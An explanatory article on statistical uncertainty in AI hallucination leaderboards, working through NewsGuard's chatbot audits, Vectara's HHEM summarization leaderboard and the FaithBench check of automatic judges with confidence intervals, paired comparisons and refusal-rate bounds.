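# Statistical uncertainty and ranking instability in published hallucination leaderboards

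## What a hallucination rate is and how uncertain it is

A hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, by hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's answers that count as false or as unsupported by a given text. Buyers, journalists and regulators quote these rates, sometimes to two decimal places. Whether a gap of one or two percentage points reflects a real difference between products depends on how the testers arrived at the rates.

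The word "hallucination" covers two failures. In the first, the model is given a text, such as an article to summarize or web pages from a search, and states something the text does not support. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations, so an unsupported statement may still be true. A faithful summary can also misinform its reader if the original article is mistaken. In the second kind of failure, the model is given no text and answers a factual question incorrectly from what it absorbed in training. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard for the first kind, based on unsupported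 statements in summaries, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis tests for the second with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### How testers make a score

The procedure is much the same for both failures. Testers collect items, such as questions or articles, and give each one to the model in a prompt. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each reply is a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of replies judged to be hallucinations.

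NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, follows these steps in its regular audit of chatbots. Talbot and Olson (2025) report the June 2025 results in *AI False Claims Monitor*. For one item, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed China secretly sending a military cargo plane to Iran, and six repeated the claim as fact. Over the whole audit, its analysts read 330 responses and found false information in 94, a rate of 28.5%. Every step can introduce error into such a rate.

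| Step | In NewsGuard's audit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing items | Ten false claims in circulation | Ten other claims might be easier or harder |
| Writing prompts | Three ways of asking about each claim | Another wording may bring another reply |
| Running the model | One reply per prompt | Chance affects the reply; settings and product versions differ |
| Judging | Human analysts read each reply | The judge misses a falsehood or flags a sound answer |
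| Counting | A false claim with only a mild caveat counts as false | Borderline replies can fall on either side of the rule |
| Dividing | By all replies, including those that decline to answer | Another denominator gives another rate |

The way refusals are counted can change a hallucination rate considerably. In June 2025, the chatbots gave 330 replies, of which 94 were false and 38 were refusals to answer. The false replies make up 28.5% of the total, or 32.2% if refusals are left out of the denominator. NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts refusals as failures, which raises the figure to 40%.

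Evaluation settings can matter as much. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, found that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an average of 55% over 16 runs on a set of hard science questions, while the model's developer had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings and adds that testers often do not report their prompt and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word.

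### The standard error and the Wilson interval

Suppose that the judge never errs and nobody disputes the prompts. The rate is still uncertain, because the testers tried only some of the items they could have tried. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of a test's items as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate on that whole supply. For yes-or-no verdicts it depends only on the measured rate *p* and the number of items *n*:

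standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points on 100 items, 0.7 on 1,000 and 0.2 on 10,000. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

The textbook 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured rate, so 5% on 1,000 items becomes 3.6% to 6.4%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the 95% refers to how often such intervals contain the true value over many studies, if all the assumptions behind them hold. It is not the probability that a particular interval contains the true rate, because that interval either does or does not.

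The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees that averages of many independent results come close to following that curve, but the approximation can be poor when there are few results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 artificial tests for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on smaller tests.

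Intervals that miss 7.5% of the time instead of the stated 5% are a modest fault, but the normal approximation has worse problems when the hallucination rate is near zero, as a good model's should be. If a model makes no errors on a small test, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, as if 20 or 30 clean answers had proved the model perfect. If it makes only a few errors, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The condition that Bowyer and colleagues give implies that this happens at a measured rate of 1% on any test with fewer than about 380 items. In their full title, they advise against the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints," but they give no fixed cut-off because the number of items needed varies from case to case.

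They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's idea was to run the reasoning the other way. The usual interval takes the standard error at the observed rate. The Wilson interval goes through the candidate true rates and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 of *its own* standard errors from the observed rate. A model with a true rate of 8% will get through 30 items without a single failure about one time in twelve, so a clean score on 30 items should not rule out 8%, and under Wilson's method it does not: the interval runs from 0 to 11.4%. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are

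(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 100% and is shifted toward 50%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for tests of AI agents with few repetitions, and reports coverage close to the nominal level with as few as three. For a score of 88% on 30 observations, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives a normal interval of 76.3% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 71.9% to 95.5%. The choice of method makes little difference on large tests. For a rate of 5% on 1,000 items, the Wilson interval is 3.8% to 6.5%.

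### NewsGuard's audit of August 2025

For a year NewsGuard published only the average over all the chatbots it audited. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that individual scores could draw undue attention to the worst performer when the flaws are industry-wide. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) then named the chatbots, explaining that the company-specific data had become robust enough to draw conclusions from. Its main finding was that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

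Euronews (2025) used the audit's figures to tell readers which chatbots were most and least likely to produce falsehoods. The OECD logged the audit in its monitor of AI incidents as *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, chatbots give false or misleading information "up to 40% of the time," although two of the ten had scored higher.

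The Decoder, a technology news site, printed scores for eight of the ten chatbots. Every score is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which fits the method NewsGuard describes, in which each chatbot gets 30 prompts, three for each of ten false claims. So the 10% for Anthropic's Claude is three prompts, and the 16.67% for Google's Gemini is five. The table lists the count and Wilson interval for each score.

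| Chatbot | Prompts failed, of 30 | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 3 | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5 | 16.7% | 7.3–33.6% |
| Copilot (Microsoft), Le Chat (Mistral) | 11 each | 36.7% | 21.9–54.5% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), Meta AI | 12 each | 40.0% | 24.6–57.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 46.7% | 30.2–63.9% |
| Pi (Inflection) | 17 | 56.7% | 39.2–72.6% |

Claude, at one end of the table, did better on these prompts than Pi, at the other, by more than chance in the selection of prompts would easily explain. The order of neighboring models is less certain. Claude failed three prompts and Gemini failed five. Even if all three of Claude's failures were also among Gemini's, which is the assumption most favorable to Claude, its lead rests on two prompts that only Gemini failed. If each of those two failures had been equally likely to fall on either model,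 both would have fallen on the same model half the time.

These intervals are probably also too narrow, because the formula treats the 30 prompts as independent when they cover only ten claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains that testers ask about each claim three times, first as an innocent user who wants the facts, then with a leading question that presumes the claim is true, and then as a malign actor trying to produce misinformation. A chatbot whose web search turns up only bad sources on a claim may well fail all three. If Claude's three failures all concerned one claim, the evidence is closer to one failure in ten, with a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 40.4%. Clustered standard errors account for items that tend to succeed or fail together. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

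Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC news reports, and the best answered more than 90% correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. An error rate of 10% on that many independent questions has an interval of 8.8% to 11.4%. The interval for Claude's 10% in the NewsGuard audit is more than eight times as wide.

Whether chatbots got worse between August 2024 and August 2025 depends on the measure. They declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 but answered every one in August 2025. False claims rose from 18% to 35% of all replies, or from about 26% to 35% of the prompts that the chatbots answered. NewsGuard's broader fail rate, which includes refusals, fell from 49% to 35%.

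None of these figures is a hallucination rate in either of the usual senses. The falsehoods are already circulating outside the model, and in the leading prompts the user presumes they are true. A chatbot that accurately reports what a propaganda site says fails the audit even though its source supports the statement. The malign prompts, a third of the total, mainly test whether the model will help write misinformation. Writers nonetheless often set these figures beside hallucination rates. The Decoder's article moves from the audit to OpenAI's admission that language models will always hallucinate, and Dataconomy presented the scores as rates of generating inaccurate information. The audit is good evidence that chatbots repeat current falsehoods, but it provides little evidence of how often they invent things.

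NewsGuard has since made the audit quarterly, with less change to the method. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) covers 11 chatbots, including the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and reports a collective rate of just over 28%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same 11 chatbots and again uses ten false claims. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR ran a separate test that asked two questions about each of 15 false narratives, and found that chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. This test also used 30 prompts per chatbot, but its result does not continue the earlier series because it had no malign prompts and used a different grading scheme.

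### Comparing two models

Testers who give two models the same items know which items each model failed, but the published totals omit this. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 items, model A fails 50 (5%) and model B fails 60 (6%), and that both fail 40 of the same items. Then A alone fails 10 items and B alone fails 20. The models either both pass or both fail each of the other 970, so those items don't help show which model is better.

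An unpaired comparison treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of items and combines their standard errors, √(0.69² + 0.75²), which gives 1.0 points. The one-point gap is then about the size expected from chance alone. A paired comparison scores each item +1 if only B fails, −1 if only A fails and 0 otherwise, then takes the average and its standard error. The average is the same one-point gap, but its standard error is 0.55 points, so the 95% interval for the gap is roughly −0.1 to 2.1 points instead of −1.0 to 3.0. The narrower interval still just includes zero. A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, so the evidence favors A only weakly.

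Pairing lowers the standard error because A's and B's failures overlap. If all 50 of A's failures had been among B's 60, the standard error would be 0.31 points and the gap more than three times that, which is strong evidence of a difference. With no shared failures, the standard error would be 1.05 points, no better than the unpaired figure. The published rates are 5% and 6% in every case, so readers cannot tell from the leaderboard alone which case applies.

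Miller describes the gain from pairing as "free," since the same questions tend to be hard for different models and the testers have already collected the data. Pairing also reduces the number of items needed. For an observed gap between 5% and 6% to reach 1.96 standard errors, an unpaired test needs about 4,000 items, and a paired test with the overlap in the example needs about 1,150. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. At around 50% accuracy, two models have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect it. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4. As Wang points out, a paired error bar belongs to a pair of models, so a single bar next to each name on a leaderboard cannot in general carry the same information.

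Readers who see error bars tend to check whether they overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, writes that this check "does not answer the question" of which model is best, and recommends an interval for the difference between models. In the example, A's Wilson interval is 3.8% to 6.5% and B's is 4.7% to 7.6%. These intervals overlap heavily regardless of how many failures the models share, even when the paired evidence for a difference is strong.

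Overlap is also misleading when the samples are separate. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the rates differ by 3.9 times the standard error of either rate, but a gap of 2.8 times is enough for a significant difference at the usual 5% level, because independent errors partly cancel. In the NewsGuard audit, for example, the intervals for Claude and ChatGPT overlap between 24.6% and 25.6%, yet the 30-point gap between their rates is 2.9 times its unpaired standard error. Clustering could lower that ratio, to about 1.7 if the three prompts on each claim always failed together. When two 95% intervals do not overlap, however, Greenland and colleagues note that a test of the difference under the same assumptions will find it significant.

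### Other items, another run, another judge

A standard error captures only some of the uncertainty in a score, so it helps to ask separately whether the score would change with other items, another run, or another judge.

The intervals above show how much a rate might vary with other items, provided the items tested resemble a random draw. NewsGuard's monthly averages show how much the choice of items can matter. In June 2025 the chatbots repeated false claims 28.5% of the time. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20%, and the August figure was 35%. The claims were new each time, and Talbot and Olson attribute June's high rate to a run of breaking news in which false claims outpaced reliable reporting. The number of chatbots also fell from 11 to 10, and the products themselves may have changed, so the choice of claims need not explain the whole swing. Still, the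 headline's "nearly doubled" compares August's 35% with 18% in an earlier August, and comparing July with the same 18% would have shown a rise of only two points. Each average covers 300 or more responses, but this reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to, because every chatbot faced the same ten claims.

When the same model is run again on the same items, its replies vary by chance. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* refers to this kind of variation. When a test takes one reply per item, the ordinary standard error already includes this chance variation along with the variation between items. But if testers repeat one set of items several times and report only the spread between runs, they leave out the uncertainty about the items,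 as Wang stresses. Runs can also differ because the thing being measured has changed. NewsGuard warns that a repeat of its audit weeks later will probably give different results because companies update their systems and new fact-checks appear online.

Adding more items to a test does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge. Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method of the July 2026 test because many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. That dispute is about what should count as a failure, so running 3,000 prompts would not settle it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much such choices matter when the judges are themselves models. On a safety test with three model judges, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 44%. On a multiple-choice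 test with an answer key and no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. In two applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model replies, Messing found that the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals kept narrowing while the error from the choice of judge and prompt stayed the same size.

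## Vectara's summarization leaderboard: sample size, refusals and a new dataset

NewsGuard's audit uses 30 prompts per chatbot. Vectara, which sells tools for building AI systems that work from a customer's documents, now tests each model on 7,731 articles, so the random choice of items affects its leaderboard far less. Published rates for unchanged models have still moved by several points, because Vectara changed the judge and later the whole test.

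For each item, Vectara gives the model an article with a prompt asking for a summary, then runs its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), on the result. HHEM scores the summary between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that are flagged this way. A flagged summary counts once, however many unsupported details it contains.

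Vectara also sells the detector, HHEM. Its post announcing the current leaderboard closes by offering readers HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. Vectara has also ranked its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which held fourth place in the April 29, 2025, table of the *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023). These commercial interests are a reason to want outside checks on the detector, though they do not make the rates wrong.

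### The first version: about 1,000 short articles

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, describe the original test set in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. The articles came from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail and had a median length of about 217 words. Vectara excluded explicit material that models might refuse to summarize. It asked each model for a concise summary that stuck to the passage. It also set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from word choice.

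By April 2025, the four lowest hallucination rates were 0.7%, 0.8%, 0.8% and 0.9%, or seven, eight, eight and nine flagged summaries out of 1,000. The Wilson interval for the leader, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, runs from 0.3% to 1.4% and includes the published rates of the first 11 models in the table.

A paired comparison would not have established the order at the top. If the runner-up failed on all seven articles that the leader failed on, plus one more, the ranking would depend on a single summary. Even with complete overlap, the weaker model would need six extra failures, 13 against seven, before the probability of such a one-sided split arising by chance fell below 5%. Larger gaps were clearer. Claude 4 Opus, at 4.8% in the August 2025 table, had an interval of 3.6% to 6.3%, well above the leaders.

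The counts assume a denominator of about 1,000, but according to the August 12, 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company fed 1,000 documents to each model and computed the rates on the 831 that every model summarized. Some published rates are impossible with 831 documents. GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5%, but 12 flagged summaries out of 831 round to 1.4% and 13 round to 1.6%. Mockingbird's 0.9% is impossible for the same reason. Vectara's description is probably out of date, and a denominator of about 1,000 fits the published rates better.

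### A new judge for old summaries

The first table in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, dated November 1, 2023, used the first version of HHEM, while the 2025 tables used HHEM-2.1. Several early models appear in both, with the same answer rates and the same average summary length to a tenth of a word. Vectara most likely kept the summaries and only rescored them.

| Model | Average summary length, both tables | Rate, November 2023 | Rate, August 2025 |
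|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 words | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 words | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 words | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 words | 5.6% | 11.3% |

The rate for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, doubled from 5.6%, while GPT-4's fell by two-fifths. Llama 2 7B's rise was nearly eight times the standard error that a reader in 2023 would have calculated, which was 0.7 points for a 5.6% rate on 1,000 articles and didn't account for the choice of judge. Llama 2 7B also changed places with the mid-sized Llama 2 13B, which went from 5.9% to 10.5%. The swap means little because the gap between them was only about three summaries in the first table and eight in the later one.

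One known difference between the judges is how much text they can process. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1 A Better Hallucination Detection Model*, the first version was limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), and version 2.0 removed the limit in April 2024. A quarter of the old articles were longer than 424 words, or roughly 550 tokens, so the first judge probably scored some summaries without the end of the article. A true statement from the missing part would then look unsupported. This could explain why some hallucination rates fell, but not why Llama 2's rose.

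It is also unclear which judge produced the 2025 tables, which an outsider would need to know to reproduce a rate. Vectara's page lists the commercial HHEM-2.1, but Tamber and colleagues name HHEM-2.1-Open, the variant that anyone can download.

### The dataset of November 2025

Vectara replaced the articles in November 2025, a change Awadallah and Mendelevitch announced in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara said models had clustered at the top of the table, so the leaderboard no longer separated them well. It also wanted longer and more varied texts, closer to what its business customers use.

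| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000, mostly news | 7,731, in ten fields including law, medicine, finance and sports |
| Length | Median about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words |
| Prompt | Summarize concisely, using only the passage | Also forbids inference, caps the length at 20% of the original and supplies a sentence for declining |
| Judge | HHEM-1.0, later HHEM-2.1 | Commercial HHEM |
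| Access | Articles and summaries public | Articles private |

Vectara classes 3,792 of the new articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a simple text is a magazine-style piece about panic attacks, and its example of a hard one is a passage from a processor's reference manual explaining which input pins determine the device's boot order.

For a rate of 5%, the 95% interval is now about ±0.5 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 on 1,000 articles. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison can detect between two models near 5% is about 0.7 points, down from 1.9 on the old test. Results for a single field, such as medicine or law, are less precise. If the ten fields were equal in size, each would have about 773 articles, and a 5% rate would have an interval of ±1.5 points.

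The new test separates models better mainly because its articles are harder, so hallucination rates range from 3.3% for the leader to more than 10% for several well-known models. A larger sample alone would not have separated the models clustered together on the old test. With 7,731 articles of the old kind, the gap between rates of 0.7% and 0.8% would still be smaller than its unpaired standard error, and it would take about 57,000 articles for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

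Adding articles does not correct HHEM's mistakes or make the mixture of articles right for a given user. Vectara chose the nearly even split between simple and complex texts, and the overall rate is an average weighted by that split. If model A hallucinates on 2% of simple articles and 9% of complex ones, and model B on 4% and 6%, B has the lower rate on Vectara's mixture, 5.0% to 5.6%. For a news service whose articles are 80% simple, A has the lower rate, 3.4% to 4.4%. Vectara publishes a breakdown by complexity for some models, which is more useful to such a buyer than the overall rank.

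The half-point figure also assumes the articles are independent. Vectara describes them as segments of text, so some may come from the same manual or report. If they do, the true interval is wider, as it is for NewsGuard, which uses three prompts per claim.

Keeping the new articles private stops developers from training models on them, which was possible with the old ones. But it also means only Vectara can make paired comparisons, which compare two models article by article. Anyone could have done this with the old dataset, because Vectara had published the articles and summaries.

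### Which models moved

Vectara reran many models from the old table on the new articles, leaving out those it considered no longer widely used. It gave exact rates for only a few in the text of its announcement, but even among these, the change of test affected some models more than others.

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.9% | 3.3% |
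| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for a later release | Over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Not listed | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Not listed | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 44th place to first, though its hallucination rate hardly changed. It was slightly behind gpt-oss-120b on the old test, by a gap that chance could easily explain, but leads it by more than six points on the new one. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are public and did not change between August and November, so the rise in its rate must come from the test or from the way Vectara ran the model.

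It is hard to tell which part of the new test raised the rates, because Vectara changed the articles and the prompt together and did not say whether the judge was the same version. Vectara attributes the higher rates to a dataset that is fresh, larger, longer and more challenging. Size cannot be a reason, since adding similar articles makes a rate more precise without raising it. Length and difficulty are plausible reasons: in Vectara's breakdowns, complex articles produced more hallucinations than simple ones, and the rate tended to rise with article length. Freshness could matter too, if some developers had trained on the old public articles. To separate these effects, Vectara would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the new prompt and judge on the old articles.

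Gemini 3 Pro's result attracted notice because the model had just come out and was among the strongest at reasoning. Its hallucination rate of 13.6% kept it off Vectara's chart of the 25 best models. The sampling error is under one percentage point, so it did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on this test. The result is not evidence that Google's larger models had got worse. A June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 2.6%, but on the old test, so the fivefold difference could reflect the change of model, the change of test or both. Separating the two effects would require scores for both models on one test or for one model on both tests.

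Vectara notes that several of the models with hallucination rates over 10% are "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The old table gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning raises the rate. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated in 14.3% of summaries, against 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-5 did better with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with and without extended thinking. Reasoning may increase hallucination more on long technical texts than on short news stories, but testing this would require comparing one model at several effort levels on the new articles.

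DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project, lists HHEM-2.3 as the new leaderboard's judge as of May 2026. The leaderboard's announcement did not name a version, so readers cannot be sure that the same judge produced the rates from November 2025 and those from 2026.

### Refusals and the missing summaries

When a model declines to summarize an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate. It reports the answer rate, the share of articles the model did summarize, in a separate column, so a ranking by hallucination rate alone omits it. Vectara warns that a model could get a low hallucination rate by declining the difficult articles, and says it reports the answer rate to reveal this.

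Suppose a model has a hallucination rate of 3.7% and an answer rate of 80.7%. Of 7,731 articles it summarized about 6,239, and HHEM flagged about 231 of the summaries. Nobody knows what the model would have written for the other 1,492. If all those summaries had been sound, the rate over all articles would be 231 out of 7,731, or 3.0%. If all had contained hallucinations, it would be 1,723 out of 7,731, or 22.3%. In general, for a hallucination rate *r* and an answer rate *a*, the rate over all articles lies between

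*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

This range is as wide as the refusal rate, here 19.3 percentage points. The sampling interval around 3.7% extends only about half a point to either side. Testing more articles would narrow that interval but not the range.

The upper bound is a worst case, not a forecast. If the model would have hallucinated on the refused articles at the same rate as on the others, its overall rate is 3.7%. If it would have done so at twice that rate, the overall rate is 4.4%. The refusals could also change which model is the better choice. A rival that summarizes every article and hallucinates on 4.5% of them is better on the full set if the first model would have hallucinated on more than 7.8% of the articles it declined. That is about twice its measured rate, which is quite possible if it declined the hard ones.

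On the old test, Vectara found that trigger words in harmless articles set off some providers' content filters, so the refused articles may not have been harder to summarize. Under the new prompt, a model must reply with a fixed sentence if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, so some refusals may also be the right response to a poor article.

The lower bound of 3.0% is the share of all articles for which this model delivered a hallucination, since a refusal contains no false summary. That figure might reasonably matter to a company that sends every refusal to a human editor and accounts for the staff time separately. A company that needs a summary of every document also has to consider what would happen with the fifth of articles the model refused.

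Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. This removes the extreme cases, but for a model at the cut-off, the bounds on the hallucination rate are still five percentage points apart, more than most of the gaps between leading models. On the old table, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 ranked sixth at 1.1% with an answer rate of 89.5%, so its rate over all articles could have been from 1.0% to 11.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.7%, had an answer rate of 100%.

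Computing every rate only on the articles that all the models summarized, as Vectara's old description said, would give the models a common denominator but discard 169 of the 1,000 articles, which at least one model declined. Adding models to the table can shrink the common set but never enlarge it, and one overcautious model can remove articles that every other model summarized. For choosing between two models, it is better to compare their rates on the articles both summarized, as long as their refusals are also reported.

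The answer rate depends on how a refusal is defined. Tamber and colleagues report that in the old test, Vectara counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. The new prompt gives models a seven-word sentence to use when declining, which the old rule would have counted as a summary. Vectara did not give the new rule in its announcement.

### Summary length

Because Vectara scores each summary as a whole, a longer summary has more chances to fail. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of containing an unsupported claim, a four-sentence summary would have a 3.9% chance of containing at least one, and an eight-sentence summary would have a 7.7% chance. Two models with the same error rate per sentence could then differ by almost four percentage points because one writes longer summaries.

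Vectara lists average summary length as context but does not adjust hallucination rates for it. In the August 2025 table, Claude 4 Opus and Cohere's Command R had similar rates, 4.8% and 4.9%, but Claude's summaries averaged 110 words and Command R's 69. Per 10,000 words of output, that is about 4.4 flagged summaries for Claude and 7.1 for Command R. This adjustment is crude, since errors need not accumulate evenly over a text, but it shows a sizable difference between the two models. Much of the variation in rates has little to do with length. Flan-T5-large, an older Google model, had a rate of 18.3% even though its summaries were the shortest in the table, averaging 21 words.

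Dividing by length would not show which summary is more useful either, because Vectara's hallucination rate does not penalize omissions. A cautious, thin summary does better than a full one with a single error. A model that copied one sentence from each article would have a rate close to zero but leave out most of what the reader wanted to know.

The cap in the new prompt limits the problem for any one article, but it allows longer summaries for longer sources, up to 40 words for a 200-word article and 4,000 for a 20,000-word report. Vectara found that the hallucination rate rises with article length. Part of that rise may come from models losing track of a long text, and part from models writing more. Publishing the average summary length for each group of articles would help to separate the two effects.

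## Checking the automatic judge against people: FaithBench and FaithJudge

People have to read the articles and summaries themselves to find out how often Vectara's detector, HHEM, misjudges a summary. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) organized such a check in *FaithBench*, using summaries from the leaderboard's original test. Many of these researchers worked at Vectara, which makes the poor results they reported for HHEM more credible.

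FaithBench has summaries of 75 articles by ten models, 750 in all. To find hard cases, the researchers ran five detectors over the leaderboard's summaries, including the open version of HHEM and two OpenAI models acting as judges. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed articles with garbled text. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked and labeled each suspect passage. At least two people read every summary.

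| Label | Meaning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the article, or adds something that is neither in it nor true | 396 |
| Benign | Not in the article, but supported by general knowledge or logic, so a reader would accept it | 84 |
| Questionable | People could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination | 67 |
| Consistent | No hallucination | 203 |

These counts come from Tamber and colleagues, who gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. Bao and colleagues used the most severe label from any annotator, and their published rates imply 424 unwanted summaries and 175 consistent ones. Combining the same annotations differently therefore changes each count by 28.

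Agreement between annotators was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, was 0.749 for distinguishing unwanted from consistent summaries. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 when the three categories were unwanted, questionable, and benign combined with consistent. Agreement was measured for these figures after a second round, in which annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

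### How accurate HHEM and other judges are

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinations it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound summaries it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so random guessing scores 50%. Tamber and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on four sets of human-labeled summaries. The summaries in AggreFact come from models older than ChatGPT, those in RAGTruth come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and those in TofuEval summarize meetings.

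| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, one claim at a time | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high with the same prompt | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |

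HHEM-2.1-Open did best on the oldest summaries and little better than chance on FaithBench. The FaithBench score is partly an artifact, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles were included. HHEM scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth, which wasn't selected this way, even though its training data included other RAGTruth examples. HHEM has only 110 million parameters, but it outperformed several much larger models.

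Vectara's published rate for GPT-4o also suggests that HHEM misses many hallucinations. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 FaithBench summaries. On the August 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o's rate was 1.5%, or about 15 flagged summaries out of roughly 1,000. If Vectara had kept the same summaries, HHEM missed at least half of GPT-4o's hallucinations, even if all 15 flags were correct. The 30 summaries alone would then put the true rate at about 3%, and any hallucinations in summaries of the other 925 or so articles would raise it.

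### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues built a better judge, FaithJudge, by adding human annotations to a language model's prompt. The prompt contains an article, other summaries of that article, and annotators' notes on the errors in those summaries. The model then judges a new summary. To test FaithJudge on FaithBench, they hid the annotations for one summary at a time and supplied those for the other nine.

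With o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model set to high effort, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The same model scored at most 68.8% on FaithBench without the examples. However, FaithJudge requires people to annotate several summaries of every article first, so it suits a small, fixed set of articles better than Vectara's 7,731.

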